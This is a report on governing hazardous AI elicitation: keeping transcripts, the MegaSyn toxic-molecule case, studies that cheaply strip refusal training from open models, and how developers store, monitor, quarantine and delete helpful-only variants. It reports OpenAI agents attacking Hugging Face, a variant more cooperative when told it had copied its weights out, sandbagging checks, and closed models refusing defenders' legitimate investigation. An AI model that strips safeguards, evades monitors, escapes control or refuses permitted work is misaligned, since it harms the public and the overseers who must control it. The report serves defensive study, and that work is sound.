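A transcript records what the testers asked, what the model answered and, for an agent, each action it took. A person can act on a dangerous answer in a transcript, and a developer can use many transcripts to train another model. Such training is a concern even if no single answer is complete, because a model can learn from the pattern across many answers.

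Kaunismaa and colleagues trained an open model on answers that a frontier model's safeguards permitted, and report that this closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the two models in hazardous chemistry. An elicited variant's transcripts contain the answers that safeguards would have blocked, so training another model on them would probably improve it more. But imitating a stronger model's solutions did little to raise gpt-oss's score on hacking challenges. Transcripts may be more useful when the weaker model lacks knowledge than when it manages its time badly or stops too soon.

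Testers need to keep transcripts so that they can tell real failures from spurious ones and outside reviewers can check their conclusions. METR read some transcripts when it reviewed OpenAI's method, and investigators used transcripts to correct OpenAI's first explanation of the attack on Hugging Face.

Developers and evaluators seem to have published little about how long they keep transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. The retention periods that AI companies publish mostly concern customers' conversations, where the main worry is privacy. A rule for elicitation transcripts would face a different problem, because the transcripts most worth checking are often the most hazardous. If testers say that a model crossed a threshold, a reviewer will want to see the answers behind that finding.

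Testers could keep scores and harmless failures for years, but hold successful dangerous answers on an isolated system only until a reviewer has checked them and any appeal or repeat test is over. They would also have to track copies. A single answer may pass through the testing software, an automated judge, a spreadsheet and a reviewer's notes, so copies may remain after the original file is deleted.

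### Exploits and molecular designs

Some outputs are hazardous without any further training. An exploit that works on widely used software can help any attacker who gets it, though one written for a practice target may be useless elsewhere. Testers can reduce this hazard by reporting the flaw to the software's makers, since a leftover copy of the exploit is much less useful once users have installed a fix. They have no equivalent way to reduce the hazard from a design for a toxic molecule.

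Fabio Urbina and colleagues described the clearest early case in 2022. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited their company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals of North Carolina, to a conference on the misuse of new technology. The company's MegaSyn software designs possible medicines and normally penalises molecules that it predicts will be toxic. For the test, the team made it reward predicted toxicity instead.

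The software generated 40,000 molecules within the team's chosen threshold in less than six hours, according to *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, the company's chief executive, that reproduces the published account. The molecules included the nerve agent VX, many other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The team could restore MegaSyn to its normal purpose simply by changing the scoring back, but they would still have the list of molecules.

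#### What the team did with the list

The team considered deleting the list but kept it. Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) reported that by September 2022 the list was in an encrypted file on a computer with no internet connection. The presenter described it as a reserve for an emergency, in case someone else generated the same molecules and started making them.

Urbina and his colleagues told the conference what they had done and then published a short paper without the list. Spiez Laboratory reviewed the paper before it was submitted. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins says that the authors had already limited the details, and that the journal and its reviewers asked them to remove more. He also says that people emailed to ask for the molecules, which the company would never share. The White House also asked for them, on a video call in March 2022. Ekins refused,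 and he told Radiolab that chemists who had the list would look for the molecules that were easiest to make.

The company stopped before checking whether anyone could make the new molecules, and it did not make or test any, so nobody knows how many of the 40,000 would be as toxic as the software predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but did not establish that the specific molecules were toxic. The results included VX and other known weapons, which is some evidence that the search was finding dangerous chemicals, but little evidence about the new ones.

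Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, told Radiolab that she found the paper too alarmist. She said that turning a molecular design into a weapon takes a lot of work, and that scientists who tried to make existing agents more harmful often failed. She thought the list would most help a state or other group that already had skilled chemists and a laboratory.

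Such a group might not need to steal the list. Ekins says that the team used datasets and software that anyone could obtain, and he thought others might already have run the same search. If so, the list adds little danger in the hands of people who can repeat the work, and more in the hands of capable chemists who can't. Locking it away is still sensible, because the company loses almost nothing by doing so and few people have a legitimate use for a list of 40,000 untested poisons.

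The team recommended that other developers offer models through an API and supply code and data only on request, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). In his slides, Ekins later credited publication with drawing more attention to misuse, but asked whether the work should have happened at all. He recommended that researchers weigh the benefits and risks before they start, and decide whether and how to share the results.

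## Publishing or withholding models stripped of safety training

Academic researchers were removing the safety training from open-weight models in 2023, two years before OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. They wanted to show that this training gave little protection once anyone could download the weights. Each team that succeeded had to decide whether to publish a model that would answer almost anything, and several kept the weights private. Since then, removing refusals has become so cheap that thousands of altered models are public, and withholding another often makes little difference.

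### What the academic studies showed

Meta hired more than 350 people and spent months testing Llama 2-Chat for harmful answers, according to *BadLlama* (2023) by Gade, Lermen and colleagues. The team then undid the safety training in the 13-billion-parameter version for less than $200. They estimated that the computing to train the original cost about $553,000. The original refused 99 per cent of 520 harmful instructions, while the altered model refused 2 per cent and did only slightly worse on most tests of general ability.

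Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, trained eight models from five organisations on just 100 harmful examples, using at most an hour of computing on one chip. The original models answered between 0 and 25.5 per cent of the harmful test questions, and the altered ones answered at least 98 per cent. The test questions came from categories missing from the training examples, and the effect carried over to Chinese and French although all the examples were in English. This suggests that the training switched off a general tendency to refuse, rather than just teaching the models particular answers.

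Closed-weight models had a similar weakness. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could train through an API. After training on ten examples, the smallest Llama-2-Chat model gave harmful answers to half of the test prompts when it had ten tries at each. Qi and colleagues also found that training on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A company that runs the fine-tuning can screen customers' data for harmful examples, but screening won't prevent this accidental damage.

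*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that larger models were no harder to alter. Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered version refused 5. The altered version also scored slightly higher on two tests of general ability.

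Gopal and colleagues (2023) looked at what someone might do with such a model. Participants questioned both Llama 2 and a copy that the organisers had stripped of its refusals and tuned for virology, trying to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The altered copy gave some of them nearly all the key information. The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show how much the model had added.

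*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove refusals without further training or examples of harmful answers. In each of 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, the researchers found a single internal direction that largely controlled refusal, and they edited the weights to suppress it. The results depended on the model and its settings. With Meta's default system prompt, which included safety guidelines, the edited Llama 2 70B complied with 4 per cent of harmful requests. Without the prompt, which anyone running their own copy can leave out, it complied with 63 per cent.

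*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that they corresponded to different directions in activation space. Removing a direction left some components of refusal in place. A model altered in this way may therefore still refuse some requests, and testers who treat it as fully compliant could underestimate what it can do.

In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) used standard fine-tuning methods to remove the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Removing it from the 8-billion-parameter version took half an hour on a free online service. According to Volkov, such work had taken hundreds of hours of computing in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023. He tested whether the altered models attempted to answer harmful questions, but had not yet measured how good the answers were.

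### What the researchers published

The studies differed in how much they made public.

| Study | Largest model altered | Reported cost or effort | Released or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 100 examples and one chip-hour | Described the data and training settings in the paper |
| Gade and colleagues | 13 billion | Under $200 | Withheld the weights, data and method |
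| Lermen and colleagues | 70 billion | Under $200, using one chip | Withheld the weights, data and exact method, but offered the test questions on request |
| Arditi and colleagues | 72 billion | No further training | Published the code and shared altered weights privately with Volkov |
| Volkov | 70 billion | Under $2.50 | Used private training data |

Lermen and colleagues gave the clearest reasons for withholding. They kept the weights private and took standard precautions against theft because someone might misuse the altered model directly. They also held back the dataset and the exact method because someone might repeat their work and misuse the result. But the title of their paper names the general technique, which was already popular. Without the details, a reader who knew how to fine-tune a model would have needed more time, but could probably still have repeated the work.

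Yang and colleagues acknowledged that publishing their method created a notable risk of misuse. They argued that attackers might use it in secret if it went unpublished, and that open discussion would encourage people to develop defences.

Gade and colleagues pointed out that other developers had already published uncensored models. The highest-ranked uncensored model of the same size on Hugging Face's leaderboard refused 13 per cent of the harmful instructions, while theirs refused 2 per cent. Keeping their model private therefore denied attackers a more compliant version of what they could already download.

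### Public uncensored models in 2026

Software can now automate the removal of safety training. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times in May 2026, quotes the maker of one such tool. He said that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that users had downloaded these models 13 million times. These are his own figures, and a download count can include the same person more than once. The FT's reporters used the tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

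Other counts are higher because they cover more than one tool. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that in late September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. A repository is a page of files, and several repositories can hold compressed or repackaged copies of the same model, so the number of distinct models is probably much smaller.

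Altered copies also appear sooner than they used to. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, citing Tech Against Terrorism's findings, reports that stripped versions of new open-weight models took more than 24 days on average to appear online in 2024 and now take less than three. In one case, stripped copies of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba appeared within a day.

#### Tech Against Terrorism's test

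In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published the second edition of its test of whether AI models would help a terrorist. It tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. The test divided 627 requests among three versions of the user: one who openly declared a terrorist purpose, one who presented the request as part of a clandestine operation, and one who claimed to be a safety researcher.

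A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 for how consistently it refused. Of the 134 models, 81 failed, including all 13 stripped models. The National reports that another 51 gave some useful advice and two provisionally passed.

Under such a strict rule, a model that gave one bad answer fails just like a model that answered everything. The scores show the effect of stripping more clearly. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about 3 after someone removed its refusals. However, the test measured whether a model supplied what the user asked for, not whether a person could carry out an attack with the answer.

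Tech Against Terrorism found almost no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested. The exception was a chatbot that a self-described National Socialist had built from a stripped model and was selling for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. The organisation also keeps a list of real attacks and plots in which people got practical help from an AI system. ENTER.CO reports that this list has more than 30 cases, but they involve at least 11 AI tools, so it isn't a count of attacks planned with stripped models.

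### The argument for withholding a stripped model

The case for keeping a stripped model private depends on four claims:

1. Releasing the model would give attackers a capability they do not already have.
2. At least one attacker would use it to cause serious harm.
3. Attackers could not make an equivalent model themselves.
4. Science would lose little if the researchers kept the model private.

If all four are true, the researchers should withhold the model. But the claims are much stronger for some models than for others.

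#### Would release add a capability?

Removing refusals leaves a model's knowledge almost unchanged, so the main advantage of a stripped copy is that it answers requests the original would refuse. An attacker can already download many other models that do this, and can sometimes get what he wants by lying to an ordinary one. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, the models gave usable answers to just under 2 per cent of requests from a self-declared terrorist, but to 16.9 per cent from someone who claimed to be a safety researcher.

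Stripping can also make a model worse. *Guardrails Under Test*, a Combating Terrorism Center article on the pilot version of Tech Against Terrorism's test, reports that the results are uncertain for the largest models and that performance often falls. For these reasons, releasing one more stripped copy of an open-weight model usually adds little hazard.

Publishing a stripped copy could add more risk if it is better than the others available. Gade and colleagues hired a contractor to rank answers by helpfulness, and the contractor generally ranked their model above the uncensored one that was already public. A stripped copy of a new and unusually strong open-weight model could also outperform every existing alternative, at least until someone else stripped the same model.

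The claim is strongest for a variant that has gained new skills or that comes from a closed-weight model. The gpt-oss variants that Wallace and colleagues kept private are an example, because their specialist training would have been harder for an attacker to reproduce than the removal of refusals.

#### Would anyone use it to cause harm?

Thirteen million downloads show that people want models with fewer refusals, but most of those people probably don't want to hurt anyone. An ordinary model may refuse to write violent fiction or explain how a piece of malware works, so a stripped copy may be more convenient. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticise a tendency in terrorism research to portray violent extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology. Tech Against Terrorism found almost no known use of these models, which supports this criticism.

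That finding is weaker evidence than it would be for a service such as ChatGPT, whose owner can search users' conversations for signs of an attack. When someone runs a model on their own laptop, no company has a record of the conversations. Investigators might learn how the model was used only by seizing the computer after a plot had failed or an attack had taken place.

Supporters of withholding can also argue that one serious misuse would be enough, since a published model cannot be recalled. *Guardrails Under Test*, Homeland Security News Wire's republished abstract of the article on Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, describes the release of open-weight models as "potentially catastrophically irreversible". This is a good reason for caution when a model would give attackers something new, but a weaker reason to withhold a model when they can already download a similar one.

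#### Could attackers make it themselves?

The argument for withholding is weaker for ordinary open-weight models, because if a research team withholds its stripped copy of a new model, someone else will probably publish another within days. In 2023, removing a model's refusals took up to $200, a set of training examples and some knowledge of machine learning. By 2026, journalists could do it in ten minutes with free software. Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that the work once took an informed and persistent person but is now much easier for an average one.

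Even so, few users of stripped models seem to make their own. By the toolmaker's figures, users downloaded each altered model about 3,700 times on average. Some could have run the software themselves but didn't bother, while others may have lacked the skill or patience. A ready-made copy could still help an attacker who is impulsive or knows little about computers.

The size of the largest open-weight models provides less protection than it might seem to. Removing refusals from a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes far more powerful hardware than a laptop, but so does running the model afterwards. An attacker who can afford to run the stripped copy can probably also afford to make it, though doing it well may be harder.

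Withholding can still delay an attacker for years instead of days if the variant depends on scarce expert data or on closed weights.

#### Would science lose much?

Gade, Lermen and their colleagues made their main point, that safety training is easy to remove, without publishing their models. They reported how often the models refused requests and how well they scored on standard tests. Later researchers found that safety training was just as easy to remove from newer models. But readers couldn't ask the 2023 models their own questions or check how useful the harmful answers were.

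Researchers can reduce this loss by sharing a model privately. When Volkov wanted to compare Arditi and colleagues' method with his own, he wrote to them and got the altered weights. This kept the weights from the public, but private sharing works better for researchers who already know one another than for an unknown student or small organisation.

Open release also helps people who defend against misuse, because they can test the models attackers might be using. Tech Against Terrorism could measure how dangerous stripped models were partly because so many were public, but its recommendations would make them harder to get. It wants hosting sites and app stores to exclude altered models that fail an independent test from their search results and recommendations, and to require proof of identity from anyone who wants access.

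Hugging Face, which would have to apply such rules, objected. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that the report offered useful tools but that some of its recommendations were incompatible with open research and could make the wider AI ecosystem less safe. He also warned against treating every stripped model as harmful. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, advanced closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate because they misclassified the work as an attack, so it used Chinese open-weight models instead.

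This example shows that refusals can hinder defenders at a bad moment, and that models a developer can't switch off or restrict are useful. It is weaker support for publishing stripped models, because CBS News does not describe the Chinese models as stripped.

The case for releasing stripped models is also weaker when safety training is easy to remove. Defenders can strip an open-weight model themselves as quickly as attackers can, so withholding a particular copy hinders most defenders about as little as it hinders most attackers. The exceptions are researchers who need exactly the same model as someone else to check a result, and groups without the staff to make their own.

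### Withholding the weights or the method

Publishing a method for removing refusals can, in principle, do more harm over time than publishing any single model made with it. A stripped model matters less as stronger models replace it, but the method can also work on models that developers have yet to build.

The history since 2023 mostly supports this. Arditi and colleagues published code for a technique that needed no harmful training examples. Alice, the AI safety company that worked with the FT, says that this kind of removal has been possible since 2024, but that recent public tools have automated it for people with ordinary computers. Such methods and tools probably contributed more to most of the altered models now on Hugging Face than did any academic team's decision to release or withhold its own altered copy.

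It is hard to say how much publishing the code sped this up. Researchers and hobbyists were already removing refusals cheaply by fine-tuning, so stripped models would have spread anyway, though perhaps more slowly and with more work for each one.

Publishing the method also helped defenders. Dombrowski and colleagues used the same kind of edit to measure how much more dangerous models become without their safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism now wants developers to test, before releasing each model, how hard it is to strip, and to publish the results. Developers could not run that test, nor could outsiders check it, without a published method for stripping models.

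Once a method for removing safety training is public and takes minutes, withholding another description of it achieves almost nothing, and withholding another stripped copy of the same open-weight model achieves only a little more. It is still worth withholding a new method that defeats a defence the public tools can't. For example, a cheap and reliable way to restore knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data would help attackers much more than another tool for removing refusals.

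Researchers can also publish part of a method, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. They judged that the benefit of openness outweighed the small help a general description would give an attacker, who would still have to collect the data and work out the training.

Companies that host removal tools face a similar decision. GitHub, which hosts the tool the FT used, told the newspaper that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps the security community. Removing a popular tool would probably inconvenience more people than removing a single altered model. But many users already have copies of the tool and could post it elsewhere.

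When an open-weight model already has a dangerous ability, the developer's decision to publish the original weights matters most. Gade and colleagues made this point in 2023, when they urged developers to assess, before releasing a model, what fine-tuning could do to it. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses its open models before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can find sufficient protections. Meta should not count a model's refusals among those protections, since anyone can remove them in minutes.

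## How developers store, restrict and delete modified variants

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, so the hazard of a helpful-only copy depends mostly on how well the developer secures the copy, controls who may use it and how, and deletes it. Customers can sometimes weaken a model's refusals through a fine-tuning API, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the altered model stays on the developer's systems. In their 2026 reports, Anthropic and OpenAI give more detail about protecting weights than about who may use a variant or when they destroy it.

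### Creation and storage

Anthropic makes a helpful-only variant whenever it tests a production model. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes these variants as lightly fine-tuned copies that refuse less often. The company uses them to estimate the worst that could happen if someone stole the model or found a highly effective jailbreak. It also uses them to write training data for its classifiers and to simulate users with dangerous knowledge when it audits other models.

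Developers keep using some modified variants after the original test. Anthropic used the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 to question the helpful-only version of a newer model, Opus 4.6, during an audit. It also used the Opus 4.5 variant to audit Claude Gov, a model for American government customers.

Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 requires much stronger protection for models that could meaningfully help with the most serious threats. A variant gets the same level as the model it came from, so it gets no extra protection under this rule. For example, the helpful-only copy of Opus 4.6 is at ASL-3, and a helpful-only copy of the weaker Haiku 4.5 would be at ASL-2.

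This is reasonable as far as theft is concerned. Anthropic sets the level by asking what a model could do if an attacker had full access to it, and participants in its bioweapons-planning trials used Claude with the safeguards removed. The level therefore already accounts for a model that doesn't refuse, and a thief could remove refusals from the ordinary weights anyway.

The rule works less well for a variant with new skills. If testers trained an ASL-2 model on expert biology data, the copy would still be at ASL-2, although it might know much more than the model Anthropic had assessed. The variants Anthropic describes have only had their refusals reduced, so this problem may not have come up.

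A variant also can't have all the protections of its safety level while testers are using it, because the ASL-3 classifiers would block much of a biology test. But the security around the stored weights can stay the same. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access, limits outgoing data, and lets only approved company devices log in to the systems that hold weights. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Other controls stop anyone from saving weights outside the company's secure storage and reject requests from unapproved networks, even if the login is valid.

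Anthropic's February inventory groups its internal models into broad categories instead of listing each one, so readers can't tell how many helpful-only variants the company holds or how many are still running.

### Access and use

Anthropic says it does not generally use helpful-only variants in Claude Code, its coding tool, or give them the opportunities for sabotage that its main models may have. Its audit of the helpful-only variant of Opus 4.6 partly supports this caution. The variant rarely refused anything, even when a system prompt told it to, and it was significantly more cooperative with prompts that described it as having already copied its weights out of the company. Anthropic found no clear sign that the variant sandbagged or meant to sabotage tests. Even so, developers have good reason to limit the tools and systems such a model can reach, as well as who can use it.

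In describing its modified variants, Anthropic doesn't say how many employees can use one, who approves them or how long their access lasts. It is more specific about customers who can use its ordinary models without the classifiers. One life-sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users have them, not counting users of Claude Gov. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations only to individuals who need them, rather than to everyone who works there.

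Anthropic also has automatic systems that check for misuse such as bioweapons development. They cover much but not all of its internal traffic, and the company doesn't say whether tests of helpful-only models are among the exceptions. Monitoring these tests is difficult because nearly every question in a bioweapons test looks like misuse. A monitor would be more useful if it compared each question with the test plan and flagged any that did not fit.

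### Misuse by employees and contractors

Apart from theft, the main risk is that someone with permission to use a variant will misuse it. An employee with a login can ask a running variant for dangerous help without copying any weights. An employee with deeper access might train a new variant without approval or switch off the safeguards on an ordinary model.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security is not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic uses this term, regardless of skill, for people who have continuing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. This probably includes many of the engineers who train and run variants. Anthropic says that defending against them would take more security than it has so far achieved.

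Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for an employee acting alone to access the weights, but it does little to stop an approved tester from asking the variant a few extra questions. In the formula for marginal hazard, this tester's chance of obtaining the variant is 100 per cent, so the hazard depends on how much more harm the variant makes possible and whether the tester wants to cause harm.

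Developers can reduce this risk by giving fewer people open-ended access. An automated program could ask the variant a fixed set of questions and return only the scores, so most of the team would never interact with it directly. A few testers would still need direct access to try new prompts and read the answers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a much higher standard for protecting against insiders. Under the version in force since July, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument must cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than products, and unauthorised changes to models. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring strong enough to stop even the chief executive from getting around it.

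Helpful-only variants are a clear example of such tools. But the standard is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. The standard also applies only once AI can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as AI and weapons development. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons, the policy recommends protection against misuse of products and theft of weights but doesn't mention employees. A helpful-only model could give an employee dangerous help in biology well before AI could automate research.

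Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. This could catch an employee training an unauthorised variant, as long as the logging works.

### The gap in Anthropic's feedback platforms

For eleven months, Anthropic had a large gap of this kind in its logging on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, where people talk to a model or rate its answers so that the developer can improve it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's disclosure, in its August risk report, that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

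The contractors' job was to provide feedback, not to elicit the models' maximum ability, and nothing in The Next Web's account suggests that anyone had removed the models' refusal training. The gap is relevant because testers doing elicitation also need to switch off classifiers, and Anthropic lost track of where it had switched them off.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the logging of who asked what. Testers sometimes have to turn off blocking to get a valid result, but they rarely need to turn off logging. If the two had been controlled separately, Anthropic could have noticed sooner that outsiders were using the setting.

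Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of them did not screen well enough to stop even relatively unskilled attackers. Anthropic thinks that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of them. The number of people made this more of a concern. If one person in 10,000 would misuse such access, a team of 50 would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including such a person, while a workforce of 50,000 would almost certainly include one. (The rate is invented.)

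Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written on the platforms during the gap. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

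How reassuring this is depends on how much misuse Sonnet 5 missed. Staff could have got some idea by reading a sample of the transcripts it had passed as harmless, but The Next Web doesn't report that they did. Anthropic could look for misuse afterwards only because it had not yet deleted the raw transcripts.

The gap was still open in February, when Anthropic published its figures on customers with exemptions. The figures left out the feedback contractors because the company had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, and says it now thinks other similar problems are more likely to exist.

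In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key for models they were not supposed to use. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

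The blogger thezvi (2026) doubts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic would notice if its models began to misbehave. He points out that Anthropic discovered its cyber tests had unintended internet access only through a large review it began after the events at OpenAI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports but did not do so in August, and he thinks it should next time.

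Besides a list of stored weights, developers need a record of every way to reach a model with reduced safeguards, showing who can use each one, which safeguards are off and when access ends. The list alone would not have revealed the feedback gap, which was not a problem with the weights. Developers could test the other routes by regularly sending a question that the classifiers should block. If the question got through, they would know that a safeguard was off.

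### OpenAI's quarantine of a research model

OpenAI had to quickly track down many copies of a model after the July attack on Hugging Face. Its response shows what quarantining a hazardous model involves, although the research model behind most of the attack was not helpful-only.

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down and that the family's weights were locked. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. But it also found another, little-used checkpoint from the same family, which it did not shut down until 29 July, six days after the family was supposedly offline. This delay occurred even though teams from across the company were working on the response.

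OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. It also began "rekeying" them, which presumably means encrypting them with new keys. This protects against someone who kept an old key, but not against someone who had already made an unencrypted copy.

OpenAI quarantined the weights but has not announced that it will delete them. Its technical report doesn't explain who can approve access to the restricted storage or how long the weights will stay there. In its August post about the incident, the company says it is "further controlling access to model weights" but gives no details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether elicited variants now have stricter rules than other models.

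OpenAI has been more specific about monitoring. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated review of the model's written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra-class models, it also requires this review for all other use with tools. The monitors look for signs that a model is deceiving people, stealing data or getting around security, and are not designed mainly to catch a person misusing a model that does as it is told. If an employee asked a helpful-only model for written advice on chemistry, the exchange might not be monitored, because the model would not need tools to answer.

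### Why deletion is hard to prove

To delete a variant, a developer has to find every copy, and one training run can leave many. In a hypothetical example, a team saves ten checkpoints during a run, and a nightly backup copies them all. The team then puts the final version on three servers and makes a compressed version, and a researcher keeps a copy for a later experiment, which brings the total to 25 copies. If the team had a 99 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others, it would have only a 78 per cent chance of deleting them all. In practice, the misses would probably not be independent, because a team that forgot about the backups would miss ten copies.

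| What may remain | Why the team might miss it | What it offers someone who finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | A separate system makes it automatically | The whole variant |
| Intermediate checkpoint | The training software saves it under another name | Nearly the whole variant, if it is from late in the run |
| Compressed copy | Another team may have made it | A slightly weaker variant |
| Adapter | It is small enough to sit among ordinary project files | The whole variant, if they have the base model |
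| Training data and settings | The team may keep them to repeat the test | A way to make a similar variant |
| Text the variant wrote | It may now belong to another project, such as a classifier | Some of the variant's dangerous answers |

Test material can also end up in another model's training data. The Next Web reports that a system Anthropic used to keep certain data out of training failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations leaked into the training data. Deleting the original files does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

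The method for making a helpful-only model is the hardest thing to get rid of, because inexpensive ways to remove refusals are already public. An employee with access to a company's ordinary weights and training tools could probably make a new helpful-only copy soon after the team deleted the old one. Deletion protects much better against people who could log in to the variant but had no access to the weights.

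Even a developer that deletes every copy would struggle to prove it. It could show an auditor a log of its deletions, but the log would omit any copy the developer had failed to inventory. A stronger method is to encrypt every copy from the start and later destroy the key, which makes even forgotten backups unreadable. An auditor could watch the developer destroy the key. But servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the auditor would still have to trust that nobody had saved a decrypted copy or a second key.

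### Keeping or deleting a variant

The main reason to keep a variant is that someone may need to test it again. A better scaffold might show that the first test underestimated the model, or an outside reviewer might question the result. Retraining the variant from the same data would produce a similar model, but small random differences could change its score, so a reviewer checking a disputed result needs the original.

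Keeping a model also helps after an incident. Transcripts can show investigators what the model did, and with a quarantined copy they can also test explanations for its behavior. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, they could have given the model the same task without the message board.

A variant remains a hazard for as long as it exists. Staff who change jobs may keep permissions they no longer need, and people forget about old checkpoints. The hazard a variant adds may fall as public models catch up with it, but its value also falls, because fewer people need to retest an old model.

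Developers can keep a variant without leaving it available for use. An employee who can't copy weights can misuse a variant only while it is running. Once a test is over, the team could shut down the servers, cancel the logins and store a single encrypted copy that two people from different departments must unlock together. It could also schedule that copy for deletion unless someone gives a specific reason to keep it. Anthropic's use of the Opus 4.5 variant to audit later models would be such a reason, though it would also require running the variant some of the time.

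The best time to delete a variant depends on how hard it would be to replace. A developer can delete an ordinary helpful-only copy early because it can easily make another that is good enough for most purposes. A variant trained on scarce expert data is harder to replace and more dangerous if it gets out, so there is more reason to store it offline until any review is finished. When the developer deletes that variant, it should consider deleting the expert data too.

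## Giving outside evaluators access to modified variants

Outside evaluators can check a developer's claim that its model is below a capability threshold, but they often need a version with fewer safeguards, for the same reasons the developer's own testers do. Giving them this version puts a hazardous model within reach of people the developer doesn't employ.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that organisations testing GPT-5's biology and cyber skills used it both with and without safety mitigations. A panel of specialists used a helpful-only model to work through their own biological scenarios, and rated how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. The ordinary model would probably have refused to continue in many of those sessions. OpenAI also let several organisations read the models' written reasoning, which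 can reveal sandbagging that the answers alone would not.

Each organisation that holds a copy of a variant is another place from which someone could steal it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance of having a variant stolen in a given year, and it gives copies to three evaluators who each have a 2 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft rises to nearly 7 per cent. Remote access creates no extra copies, but it adds logins that someone could steal and people who could misuse them.

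The clearest documented cases of outsiders reaching restricted models involve contractors rather than evaluators. They include the Anthropic contractors who got a key to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the feedback platforms that ran for eleven months without biological classifiers. There appears to be no public case of an evaluator leaking a helpful-only variant, but this is only weak evidence that evaluators are secure, because few seem to have held such a variant's weights.

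### Forms of access

| Form of access | What the evaluator can measure | Where the variant sits | Main added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries to a helpful-only variant | What it can do with good prompts, tools and scaffolds | Developer's servers | Stolen logins, misuse by testers, transcripts on the evaluator's computers |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's interface | How much further training adds | Developer's servers | A new and possibly stronger variant, and its training data |
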